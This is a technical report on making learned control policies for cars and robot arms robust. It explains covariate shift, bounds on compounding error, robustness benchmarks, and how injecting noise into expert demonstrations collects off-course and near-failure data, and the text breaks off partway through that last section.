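# Collecting edge and near-failure data to make learned control policies robust

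## Learned control policies and what counts as the edge of a state space

A learned control policy is a program that steers a physical system such as a car, a robot arm or a drone. Engineers write a conventional controller's rules by hand, but a learned policy gets its rule from recorded examples or trial and error, so its abilities depend heavily on which situations its training data contains. Most recordings show smooth operation because developers ask competent operators to make them. Many robotics researchers argue that such data leaves a policy unable to recover once it drifts off course, and that the remedy is to collect data from the edges of the system's range, including situations close to failure.

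### States, actions and policies

For a car that must keep to its lane, the state is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next: its position across the lane, the angle between its heading and the road, its speed, the grip of its tyres, and the bend ahead. The state space is the set of all possible states. An action is a command to the steering or the pedals, and the policy is the learned rule that turns the observed state into an action. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the alternating sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on until the run ends.

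Researchers rarely give a policy the whole state. In lane-keeping experiments, they supply either the car's true lateral position and angle or the image from a front-facing camera, according to the *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). A camera image is only an observation of the state. A single frame does not show speed, and dry asphalt can look much like asphalt under a film of ice, although the two call for different steering. Past frames help a policy infer speed. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy in a real driver-assistance system that takes in the last two seconds of camera images and outputs a desired turning curvature and acceleration.

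Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train such a policy. An expert, usually a human driver, drives the car while a computer logs what the car observed and what the driver did. The developer then breaks the trajectories up into M separate pairs of state and action and fits a neural network to them by ordinary supervised learning. For continuous actions such as steering, Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the usual quantity to minimise:

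(1/M) Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − μ(sⱼ, θ)‖²

Here aⱼ is the expert's action in state sⱼ, μ(sⱼ, θ) is the action the network outputs, and θ is the network's adjustable parameters. The formula measures how closely the network agrees with the driver in the states the driver visited. It has no term for staying on the road, and a driver who never drifts provides no examples of steering back.

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded expert. The policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to collect more of it. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used this method to teach a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The reward was forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the value of a state amounted to the average distance the car would still cover before a fault. During training they added random noise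 to the commands to gather data outside the narrow band of states that a good policy visits. Whenever the car left its lane and reached what they call an "unrecoverable position", the safety driver took control and returned it to the centre, so the data still stopped where the driver decided to intervene.

### How a policy's actions shape its own data

A learned control policy's actions affect the inputs it receives next. This breaks the assumption, behind most of statistical learning, that examples are independent draws from one fixed source. Developers of an image classifier can make that assumption because mistaking a cat for a dog does not affect the next photograph. Suppose a policy steers a car at 20 metres per second with its heading one degree off. The car drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres each second, so with 85 centimetres to spare on either side, it touches the line after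 roughly two and a half seconds. Each image on the way differs from what the camera would have recorded under better steering. A human driver corrects the same error early, so logs of human driving contain hardly any images from 80 centimetres off centre.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced notation that the field still uses. In it, d_π is the average distribution of states that a policy π visits over a run, and d_π* is the same distribution for the expert π*. Behaviour cloning minimises expected error under d_π*, but how well the policy performs in use depends on its error under d_π. When the dynamics are complex and unknown, developers cannot compute d_π in advance, so they have to run the policy to sample from it, and every change to the policy changes the distribution.

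Covariate shift is the gap between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets when it acts. Statisticians use the term for any change in the distribution of inputs between training and use. In control, the policy's own actions help produce the change. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) contrasts this feedback loop with ordinary supervised learning, where a low error on held-out examples implies a low error in use. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a driving policy, by contrast, can match the expert closely on held-out logs and still make large errors on the road, because the logs test it only where the expert went. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) ranks covariate shift among the primary obstacles to trusting cloned policies in the real world.

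Besides wrong actions, Santana lists random variation in the environment, noisy sensors and delays between command and movement as causes of drift. A gust of wind, for example, would push even a perfect copy of the expert to one side. Whatever the cause, the policy ends up in a state that the training data covers thinly, where it is more likely to err again. This growth of small mistakes into larger ones is called compounding error.

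### Three meanings of "edge"

The literature has no settled definition of an edge case. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, attribute this partly to the fact that any threshold for "rare" depends on the vehicle, where it operates and what the regulator requires. They define an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention, where "rare" still means frequent enough to cause problems across a full fleet. This definition works for planning safety tests, but for training data it combines three properties that are better treated separately.

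One meaning of "edge" is rarity in the data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) places corner cases in the low-density regions of the training distribution. Whether a state is rare therefore depends on the dataset. Fog, for example, is rare in recordings from a desert city but common in recordings from a foggy coast. A state is no longer rare once enough new recordings of it are added.

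How close a state is to failure depends on the physics of the system. The recoverable set contains the states from which some sequence of permitted actions still avoids failure, and a near-failure state lies inside that set but close to its boundary. For example, a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second, with no room to swerve and brakes that can slow it at 8 metres per second squared, needs v²/2a, or about 56 metres, to stop. At 60 metres from the obstacle the car is in a near-failure state, and at 50 metres no policy can prevent a collision, however much data it was trained on. The boundary is seldom this easy to calculate, and a later section covers methods for finding it.

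The remaining sense of "edge" concerns extreme conditions. Friction, load and visibility are strictly parts of the state, but they change slowly or not at all during a run, and engineers treat them as parameters with a working range. Rahmani and colleagues cite a definition of an edge case as a single parameter at its limit, such as exceptionally low visibility. Conditions also affect which states are recoverable. If rain halves the braking in the example above, the stopping distance doubles to about 112 metres, and a car 80 metres from the obstacle is outside the recoverable set even though its position and speed are unchanged.

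It is easy to find cases where the three senses diverge:

- An unusual object far from the drivable area is rare in the data but poses no challenge to the car. The example comes from Rahmani and colleagues, who count it as an anomaly and not as an edge case.
- Tailgating is common and dangerous. If two cars at 30 metres per second can brake equally hard and the rear one reacts half a second late, it needs a gap of 15 metres. A commuter who habitually follows at 16 metres fills the log with near-failure states.
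- A car at walking pace on an empty icy road has almost no grip, yet it is in little danger. For a fleet that works through northern winters, the recordings are not even scarce.

A search for unusual images would find the odd object but miss the tailgating. Safety engineers use the term "critical scenario" for cases like the tailgating, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) defines such a scenario by its potential risk of harm. Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard that the review cites, that risk depends on both the likelihood of the scenario and the severity of the harm, so tailgating is riskier because it is frequent.

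A corner case is a combination of several extremes. If friction is plotted along one side of a rectangle and load along the other, a vehicle on an icy road is on an edge, and a fully laden lorry on an icy road is in a corner. With n conditions, each with a lower and an upper limit, there are 2ⁿ corners. Ten conditions give 1,024, and a test programme that varies one condition at a time reaches none of them. This term, too, is used loosely. The definition that Rahmani and colleagues cite does not require any single value to be extreme, so moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking can together make a rare and difficult scene. *A-Eye* (2022) reports a broader technical usage, in which a corner case is any special situation outside normal operating parameters. Below, "edge data" means any examples from rare, extreme or near-failure states.

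### Robustness and how to measure it

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, define robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes, and distinguish it from safety, which concerns the limits on risk. By this definition, a robust control policy keeps succeeding despite disturbances during a run (a gust or a late command), odd starting states (a car that begins at an angle to its lane), and changed conditions (a heavier load).

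To measure it, a researcher runs the same policy with and without a perturbation and compares the success rates. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven robot policies on 40 simulated manipulation tasks. All seven were vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. The test applied 22 perturbations at three strengths with five random seeds, for a total of 13,200 perturbed runs per policy against 200 clean ones. The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of clean runs and 40% to 63% of perturbed ones. The paper reports the loss both as a drop in percentage points and as a retention ratio, perturbed success divided by clean success, which ranged from 50% to 65%. Both measures need to be read alongside the success rates, because a policy that succeeds in 10% of clean runs and 9% of perturbed ones drops only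 one point and retains 90%, but is useless because it usually fails.

Success on clean runs poorly predicted success under perturbation. Two of the policies, AVA-VLA and CogACT, scored 95% and 94% on clean runs, but 50% and 58% under perturbation. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found a similar reversal among six models. The model with the highest clean average fell to 74% under perturbation, while the most robust model, at 85%, had ranked below several others on the clean tasks.

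In *LIBERO-MOR*, 17 of the 22 perturbations corrupt the camera image, the instruction or the robot's sense of its own joints, and another adds a distracting object to the scene. Only the other four interfere with the motion itself, so the headline retention ratio, which averages over all the perturbations, is a poor measure of recovery from a physical deviation. Even among those four, delayed commands cut the average retention ratio to 48%, whereas dropped commands left it at 70%.

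Shifting a robot's starting position is a closer test of what happens when it goes off course. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired every perturbed run of a kitchen robot with a clean run that had the same scene, task and random seed. They displaced the robot's base by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2, 5 or 10 centimetres, and turned it by a similar number of degrees. The success rate was 73.8% in the clean runs and fell by 7.5, 15 and 26.3 percentage points as the displacement grew. The smallest drop might be chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. The net drop also understates how many outcomes changed. At the smallest displacement, 14 of the 80 pairs went from success to failure and eight went from failure to success. The evidence is narrow, since it covers one policy in simulation on four tasks. Wang and colleagues selected these from sixteen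 because the policy could do them reliably enough when nothing was disturbed.

A larger test had a similar result. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a benchmark with seven kinds of perturbation, one of which changes the robot's initial state. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 96.75% of standard runs and, with no further training, in 60.77% of 1,550 runs from changed starting states. The policy succeeded in 94.92% of runs under changed lighting, but the categories were not equally difficult, so these figures cannot be used to rank the causes of failure.

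Both *LIBERO-MOR* and *RoboCasa-Shift* perturb one factor at a time, so neither tests a corner case. A drop in success can also include failures from states that the policy handles badly and from states where no policy could have succeeded. Wang and colleagues checked that their displaced starts were valid simulator states, but they did not establish that the task was still achievable from each one. Running an expert from the same starts would separate the two kinds of failure.

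Edge data consists of examples from rare, extreme and especially near-failure states. This report examines the claim that a policy trained with edge data keeps more of its success under disturbances, unusual starting states and changed conditions than one trained on the same amount of data from smooth, successful operation. The proposed reason is that edge data provides the right actions for states that a competent expert almost never visits but that the policy will reach through its own errors or outside disturbances.

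## Why policies trained on ordinary runs break down off course

Since 2010, theorists have tried to quantify compounding error. They calculate how much worse than the expert a cloned policy can perform when it acts on its own, given how closely it matches the expert on the expert's own runs. Their results range from no penalty for longer runs to errors that double at every step. The results differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the actions, the system and the data, and those assumptions largely determine whether a developer needs edge data.

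### Growth with the square of the run length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the theorem that later work builds on. Suppose a run lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states on the expert's runs. Then the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

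One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make its first mistake. Each of the T steps adds ε on average, so the chance that a run contains any mistake is at most Tε. The other factor comes from the loss after that mistake. Until the policy first departs from the expert, it visits the states that the expert would have visited, and ε describes its error rate correctly. After that, it may be in a state that the training data does not cover, so the proof has to assume the worst case, a loss of 1 at every remaining step, up to T in total. The total loss can therefore grow with T² even if the policy's errors do not get larger, as long as the policy never recovers from its first mistake.

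With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound on extra cost is 10 out of a possible 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would be 0.1.

An example with three states shows that actual losses can come close to the bound. The expert leaves the start state on the first step, enters a good state and stays there at no cost. The cloned policy copies the expert perfectly in the good state but errs in the start state one time in ten, which averages out to one error in a thousand over 100 steps. An error takes the policy to a third state that is absent from the recordings, where it stays for the remaining 99 steps at a cost of 1 per step. The expected extra cost is 0.1 × 99, or 9.9.

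Ross and colleagues cite a milder case that Kääriäinen published in 2006. A program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own previous prediction to work from. The formula they quote gives about 4.7 mistakes over 100 items for an error rate of one in a thousand.

### When the expert can undo a mistake

Assuming that every mistake adds T to the total cost is too pessimistic if mistakes are easy to undo. In the 2011 paper that introduced DAgger, Ross and colleagues replaced T with u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a policy has error rate ε in the states it reaches itself, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

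The proof replaces the expert with the learned policy one step at a time. Compare a run in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes with a run in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The only difference is who chooses the action at step t, in a state that the policy reached. The policy and the expert disagree there with probability ε on average, and a disagreement adds at most u to the run's total loss. Replacing the expert at all T steps therefore adds at most uTε.

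The bound is useful when the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, returning to the states it would have visited anyway, because u then stays small however long the run is. An attentive driver on a wide road, for example, corrects a slip of the wheel in a second or two. On a cliff road the same slip can end the journey, in which case u is of order T and the bound again grows with the square of T.

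The quadratic bound, T²ε, uses the policy's error on the expert's runs, while the linear bound, uTε, uses its error on its own runs. A developer who wants to apply the linear bound therefore needs on-policy data, which consists of states the learned policy itself reached, each paired with the expert's action. DAgger, described in a later section, collects such data in rounds. Ross and colleagues proved that after roughly uT rounds, with unlimited data in each, at least one of the resulting policies exceeds the expert's cost by at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states gathered so far. It can be much larger than the error on the expert's runs if the network is too simple to copy the expert in so many different situations.

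The value of u also depends on which states the policy visits, because it is the maximum over those states. One wrong action may do almost no harm well inside the recoverable set, but it can make recovery impossible close to the boundary. A policy that often enters near-failure states therefore loses the benefit of the linear bound, even if it errs no more often than one that avoids them.

### Cloning without a penalty for long runs

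Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which maximises the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's recorded actions. Assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state and belongs to a finite set Π of candidate policies. After n recorded runs, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

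8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest total reward that a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates and a thousand runs, the shortfall is at most 14% of R at 95% confidence. The run length T does not appear, whereas the older bound, for cloning that simply counts wrong actions, has an extra factor of T. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly instead of quadratically.

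The improvement comes from counting whole runs instead of single steps. The policy and the expert produce identical runs until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree anywhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. If runs with a disagreement are rare among the expert's recordings, they are therefore also rare among the policy's own runs, and each one loses at most R. Training with the logarithmic loss reduces the rate of such runs in proportion to log|Π|/n, however long the runs are. A mistake can still lose as much as in Ross and Bagnell's analysis, but it happens less often.

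This result depends on the policy using the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. If each step has its own parameters, log|Π| grows with T, the quadratic dependence on T returns for per-step rewards, and DAgger regains its advantage. The result also requires the expert to be among the candidate policies. If the best candidate errs at some rate on the expert's runs, behaviour cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions can lose up to RT times that rate. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), which studies learners that cannot represent the expert, also describes behaviour cloning's errors as compounding quadratically. In driving, the candidates can easily fail to include the expert, because a policy that sees only camera images cannot copy a driver's response to ice that the images do not show.

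To test the theory, Foster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train experts on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They cloned each expert with a network of the same architecture, so the clone could represent the expert's policy. For a given number of recorded runs, the performance gap between clone and expert did not grow significantly as the runs became longer. The gap did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

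Foster and colleagues also proved that no method improves on this linear growth for every set of candidate policies, even if it can query the expert during training and every mistake is easy to undo. Exploration can still help on particular problems. In one example they constructed, an extra state reveals which of two candidates is the true expert, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits this state can copy the expert perfectly after a few episodes. Cloning and DAgger both miss it, and their losses remain proportional to T/n. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it proves that visiting a state off the expert's path can help a learner more than any number of ordinary recordings.

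The more serious limitation for robustness is that the guarantee holds only for runs under the same conditions as the recordings. It bounds how often the policy's own mistakes take it off the expert's path, but does not cover what happens after an unfamiliar disturbance, such as a stronger gust, pushes it off.

### Exponential growth under continuous control

The argument about whole runs counts any difference from the expert as a disagreement, even a steering angle of 2.01 degrees instead of 2.00. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner cannot match the expert exactly when actions are real numbers. Given n examples, it can estimate a curve whose slope has a known limit to within about 1/n, but in the worst case the estimate still differs from the true curve at practically every point, so the rate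 of disagreement stays at 100%. A policy for continuous control makes a small error at almost every step, and the outcome depends on whether the system damps or amplifies those errors.

A system is stable, in the sense that they use, if the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. A hanging pendulum with friction settles down after a push, while a pole balanced on a fingertip tips further over unless someone corrects it. Their most general result concerns systems that may be unstable when left alone but that the expert keeps stable. They constructed a family of such problems in which a learner can reach a small average error εₙ on the expert's runs, and εₙ shrinks as the number of recorded runs n grows. For every learning algorithm, however, some problem in the family produces an error in use of at least a constant times

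min(2ᵀ εₙ, 1)

The doubling turns an error of one in a million into an error of order one in about 20 steps. The result applies to every algorithm that sees only the expert's own runs, including offline reinforcement learning that knows the reward, and to every kind of policy, including randomized policies and those with memory. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, conclude that no purely algorithmic change can avoid this problem and the distribution of the demonstrations has to change. This is the clearest theoretical argument for collecting data away from the expert's usual path.

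The theorem applies only to systems with many state variables. It covers runs of at most e^(d/8)/2 steps, where d is the number of variables, so a run of 100 steps needs at least 43 variables. With a single variable, a policy can sometimes avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues describe an unstable system whose direction of growth the learner does not know. A policy with memory can work out the direction from the first step and cancel the growth afterward.

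Errors can also compound in stable systems if the policy is simple, meaning that it is smooth, responds only to the current state, and either uses no randomness or adds the same noise in every state. For such policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove error growth of at least 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling, even though the system is stable both uncontrolled and under the expert. Their proof centers on two systems, each with two state variables and its own expert. The recordings vary along only one axis, where the two systems and their experts look identical. Copying the expert there cancels a coupling between the axes that helped keep one of the systems stable, so the policy must also respond correctly along the axis that the recordings never show. With the construction's free parameter set to one half, one system needs a gain between −2.5 and −0.5 on the unrecorded axis, and the other needs a gain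 between −0.125 and 1.875. No gain works for both, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it has.

They also trained policies on a system built in this way. As training went on, the policies performed worse when run on the system, even though their error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions outperformed every learned policy, because a stable system damps random errors, while a bad feedback rule keeps feeding its errors back into the system. The exponential growth in error disappeared with action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at a time and carries them all out before observing the state again.

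The horizon-free bound and the exponential one are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Foster and colleagues assume that the learner can learn to match the expert exactly, which is realistic when the actions are discrete or the expert is one of a finite list of candidates. Simchowitz and colleagues assume continuous actions and an expert from a class so rich that some error always remains. They also assume that the learner does not know the system's dynamics. If it did, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable, and the errors would not compound. Their lower bounds are worst cases, so they prove that errors compound exponentially on some systems, but not on every robot. Cloning held up well on Walker2d, for example, even though its actions are continuous.

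Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a positive result. Plain behaviour cloning is enough, even for a system that is unstable without control, if the expert keeps the system stable and its recorded states have a smooth probability density over a region instead of lying along a thin line. The error in use is then at most the training error plus a small term, multiplied by a factor that grows only linearly with T. This condition requires data that covers the neighbourhood of the expert's path, but no examples close to failure.

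### A system with one state variable

A system with a single state variable makes these effects easy to check by hand. Let x be an offset from the centre, u the correction that the policy applies, and x′ the offset one step later:

x′ = 1.2x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.3

Without correction, the offset grows by 20% per step. The expert applies u = −0.9x, clipped at the limit of 0.3. For offsets up to one third, the clipping has no effect, and the expert reduces the offset to 0.3x in one step.

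The limit on u determines the recoverable set. From a positive offset, the strongest correction gives x′ = 1.2x − 0.3, which is the same as

x′ − 1.5 = 1.2 (x − 1.5)

Under full correction, the system's distance from 1.5 grows by 20% per step on either side. The system therefore moves back towards the centre if it starts below 1.5, moves further away if it starts above 1.5, and stays where it is at exactly 1.5. By symmetry, it can return to the centre if and only if |x| < 1.5.

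Suppose the expert starts at the centre and nothing disturbs it. Every recorded pair is then x = 0, u = 0. Any value of the gain k in u = −kx fits these recordings perfectly, and more recordings of the same kind do not help. If training settles on k = 0, an offset of 0.01 grows to 0.06 after ten steps, 0.38 after twenty and 1.65 after twenty-eight, by which time no permitted action can bring it back. The expert would have cut the initial offset to 0.003 in one step.

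For small offsets, the next offset is (1.2 − k)x, which is smaller in magnitude than x whenever k lies between 0.2 and 2.2, so the learner does not need to match the expert's gain exactly. A few recordings from slightly off centre would rule out a gain of zero, if they captured the expert's actions accurately enough.

The same action error has very different consequences in different places. Suppose a policy follows the expert's rule but always adds 0.1 to the action. Near the centre, the offset follows x′ = 0.3x + 0.1 and settles at 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, which is harmless. At x = 1.4, the expert applies −0.3 but the faulty policy applies −0.2. The offset grows to 1.48 and then to 1.576, where even full correction can't bring the system back. The expert also has little margin at 1.4 and needs 14 steps at full correction to bring the offset below one third. A loss function that averages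 squared errors gives the error the same weight in both places.

### Why spread-out states carry more information

Suppose that each logged action contains a random recording error with standard deviation s. If the learner fits k by least squares to n pairs within the range where the expert's rule is linear, the standard error of its estimate is

s / (√n · σₓ)

where σₓ is the root-mean-square distance of the recorded states from the centre. The number of samples counts only through its square root, whereas the spread counts in full. States that are 50 times as spread out therefore give the same precision with 2,500 times fewer samples. For example, let s be 0.03 and let the target be a standard error of 0.05. With a spread of 0.006 the learner needs 10,000 samples, and with a spread of 0.3 it needs four.

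Longer recordings do not make up for a lack of spread in the offsets, because a competent expert keeps shrinking them. If a run starts from offset x₀ and nothing disturbs it, the expert shrinks the offset to 0.3x₀, then 0.09x₀, and so on. The precision of the estimate depends on the sum of the squared offsets, which never exceeds 1.1x₀² however long the run lasts. The first two steps supply 99% of that sum. A better expert shrinks the offsets faster, so its recordings stop being informative about how it controls the system even sooner.

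Optimal experimental design is the statistical study of which measurements are most informative. To estimate the slope of a straight line, for example, it is best to take half of the measurements at each end of the permitted range. Control engineers use a related condition, persistent excitation, when estimating a system's parameters while it runs. It requires the signals to keep varying in every relevant direction, which they don't do during a steady run at the centre of a lane. Zhang and colleagues argue that imitation needs less variation than this. Noise added to the expert's actions, the subject of the next section, pushes the system in the same directions as a learned policy's errors, and those are the directions in which the policy needs examples of the expert's response.

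The argument for measuring at the ends of the range holds only if the relationship is linear across the whole range. In the example, the expert's rule is linear only up to an offset of one third, where the correction reaches its limit. The best place to measure the gain is therefore just inside that point, less than a quarter of the way to the boundary of the recoverable set.

### Training only at the edge

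A developer who takes the case for edge data too literally might record the expert only at x = 1.4 and x = −1.4, where its actions are −0.3 and 0.3. A linear learner fits both points perfectly with a gain of 0.3/1.4, or 0.214, barely above the minimum of 0.2. Near the centre, each step reduces the offset by only 1.4%, so the policy takes 49 steps to halve it, while the expert more than halves it in one. The policy also barely resists a steady push. Adding 0.1 to the action at every step drives it from the centre past 1.5 in 17 steps, but shifts the expert by only 0.14.

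A more suitable model would not solve the problem. Suppose the learner knows the expert's rule is linear with a clip and only has to find the gain. Any gain of 0.214 or more produces the full correction at 1.4, so the learner cannot tell from the recordings whether the gain is 0.3, 0.9 or 3. A gain of 3 would make the system unstable near the centre. Spread in the data adds information about the gain only where changing the gain would change the action.

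Adding ordinary data has limited benefit for the linear learner. If half of the recordings come from ±0.3 and half from ±1.4, least squares gives a gain of 0.244, and the policy still needs 16 steps to halve a small offset. Each distant point has about 22 times the weight of a near one in the fit, because the weight grows with the square of the offset. The learner cannot match both regions because it can adjust only one number. A flexible network could, given examples from both. Recordings from around one third would teach it how to respond to everyday disturbances, and recordings from 1.4 would teach it to apply the full correction where a slightly weaker one would not prevent failure.

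No rescue succeeds beyond x = 1.5, so there are none to record. From x = 1.6, the full correction of −0.3 leads to 1.62, then 1.644 and 1.673. The expert takes the same action as at 1.4, but here even a policy that copies it perfectly fails. Training on such data makes the linear learner worse. Fitted at ±1.6, it gets a gain of 0.1875, which is below the minimum of 0.2, so even the smallest offset from the centre grows by just over 1% per step.

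Recordings from unrecoverable states can still help a developer locate the boundary or help a policy limit the damage. The car in the previous section cannot avoid an obstacle 50 metres ahead, but braking fully reduces its impact speed from 30 to 10 metres per second.

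## Disturbing the expert during demonstrations

A developer can record how an expert recovers from off-centre positions by pushing the system off course while the expert is in control. To create the disturbance, a computer can add random noise to the expert's commands, or a second person can interfere with the scene. Unlike DAgger, neither method requires a half-trained policy to drive the car, because the expert stays in control for the whole run.

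### Noise in the command but not in the label

Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple version of noise injection with two settings: σᵤ, the size of the noise, and α, the share of runs that stay undisturbed. (Their algorithm uses α in this sense, although one sentence of the paper reverses it.) To collect n runs, the developer takes these steps:

1. Record αn clean runs, in which the expert acts as usual.
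2. In every other run, let the expert choose its action π*(x) for the current state x at each step.
3. Draw a random vector z of length at most 1 and send π*(x) + σᵤz to the motors.
4. Log the state x with π*(x), the action the expert intended, and leave the noise out of the log.
5. Pool all the runs and train a policy on them by behaviour cloning.

The one-variable system from the previous section, x′ = 1.2x + u with the expert u = −0.9x, shows the benefit. Suppose the system starts at the centre, with noise drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The expert first commands 0, a noise draw of 0.08 moves the offset to 0.08, and the expert responds with −0.072. The log now contains an offset and a command that reveal the gain of 0.9, which undisturbed runs from the centre would never do. With the recording error of 0.03 used earlier, the learner needs about 98 samples to estimate the gain with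 a standard error of 0.05. If the developer halves the noise, the learner needs about 393.

Logging the executed action instead of the intended one would lose most of this benefit. If the next noise draw is −0.03, the motors receive −0.102 at an offset of 0.08, which suggests a gain of 1.275. Such errors average out, but the learner needs about 462 samples instead of 98. Increasing the noise cannot bring that number below 364, because the label errors grow in proportion to the spread of the states.

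Zhang and colleagues compared noisy and clean labels on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors. At σᵤ = 1, the noise shifts each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Policies trained on noisy labels at this level failed badly, while clean labels from equally disturbed runs improved performance. Small errors in the labels may do little harm, though. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) added a little noise to both the executed and the recorded actions of a program that fits a gear onto a shaft. Without the noise, the program inserted the gear so precisely every time that a learner would easily have strayed from the narrow range of states in the data.

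### Where random noise sends the system

Plain random noise is equally strong in every direction of the action space, but the resulting states spread unevenly because some deviations fade at once while others persist and accumulate. Zhang and colleagues describe this spread with the controllability Gramian, a matrix from control theory.

To derive it, they treat the system as approximately linear close to a clean run of the expert. Let δₜ be the difference between the disturbed and the clean state at step t, and let wₜ be the noise in the action. Then

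δₜ₊₁ ≈ (Aₜ + BₜKₜ) δₜ + Bₜwₜ

The matrix Aₜ describes how the next state changes with the current state, Bₜ how it changes with the action, and Kₜ how the expert's action changes with the state. The bracket therefore combines the system's own behaviour with the expert's correction. A push at step s reaches step t after passing through all the brackets in between. If Φ(t, s+1) is the product of those brackets, the Gramian adds up the effects of all earlier pushes:

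Wₜ = Σₛ Φ(t, s+1) BₛBₛᵀ Φ(t, s+1)ᵀ, for s from 1 to t − 1

If the noise in each component of the action has variance σ², the covariance of δₜ is approximately σ²Wₜ. The disturbed runs spread out furthest along the eigenvectors of Wₜ with the largest eigenvalues.

Suppose a system has two independent offsets, each with its own motor, and at every step the expert removes 10% of offset A and 90% of offset B. Under equal noise, the variance of A settles at 1/(1 − 0.9²), or 5.3, times the variance of the noise, and that of B at 1.01 times. If the noise is replaced by a policy that copies the expert except for a small constant error e in both commands, offset A drifts to 10e and offset B only to 1.1e. The noise therefore spreads the data most along A, where the policy most needs examples of the expert's response.

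The match arises because a policy's errors enter the system through the same motors as the noise. Zhang and colleagues show that the learned policy stays close to the expert if it copies both the expert's actions on the clean run and how those actions change along the strongly excited directions. The policy can have some error along weakly excited directions, because errors there grow slowly. The method therefore works even if some variables can't be controlled.

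However, outside disturbances can bypass the motors. A gust can tilt a drone in a way that no combination of rotor commands could in the same time, and a person can move a cup that a robot arm has not yet touched. Noise in the robot's commands gives no examples of the cup's new position, because the Gramian has no spread in that direction before contact. The case for noise injection is therefore stronger for the policy's own errors than for outside disturbances.

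### A guarantee for mixed data

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 replaces the exponential growth of errors described in the previous section with growth proportional to the run length T. It compares two quantities:

- The trajectory error E_run measures how far the learned policy departs from the expert when both start from the same state. At each step, it takes the squared difference between their states plus the squared difference between their actions, caps the sum at 1, and adds up the results over the run.
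- The demonstration error E_demo is the total squared error of the policy's actions over a recorded run, averaged over a mixture of half clean and half noisy runs.

The theorem states that

E_run ≤ C · T · E_demo / σᵤ²

where C depends on the system and the expert but not on T. It rests on three conditions. The dynamics, the expert and the learned policy must all be smooth, which means that their slopes change gradually and have no jumps. The expert must stabilise the system, so that two runs under its control that start apart, or receive different pushes, converge exponentially once the pushes stop. The noise must also stay below a limit set by the smoothness of the expert and the dynamics.

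Legged robots and robot hands can break the smoothness condition when a foot or finger makes contact, because the forces change abruptly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some controllers also break it, including those that solve an optimisation problem at each step. They expect a version of the theorem to hold for piecewise smooth systems, but have not proved one. Developers also can't easily use the bound to calculate how much data a particular robot needs, because C combines constants that are hard to measure.

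The linear growth with run length T may also be pessimistic. In a more detailed version of the analysis, the trajectory error is a constant times the error on clean runs, plus T times the total chance of large mistakes on the mixed data. Under mild conditions on how the errors are distributed, the second term shrinks faster than the first as data accumulates, so with enough recordings the run length no longer matters. The developer needs enough noisy runs to make the policy stable near the expert's path, but more noisy runs after that add little.

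### Why noisy runs alone are not enough

An expert under constant disturbance may never visit the states it would normally occupy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the data can then lack the states where the policy will spend most of its time.

Their example is the system x′ = x + u, where x and u are vectors and the expert applies u = −x. Without noise, the expert reaches the origin in one step and stays there. With noise, it cancels the previous offset at each step, so the new state is just the latest noise draw, σᵤz. In many dimensions, a random point in a ball almost always lies far from the centre, so nearly all the recorded states after the start lie more than σᵤ/2 from the origin.

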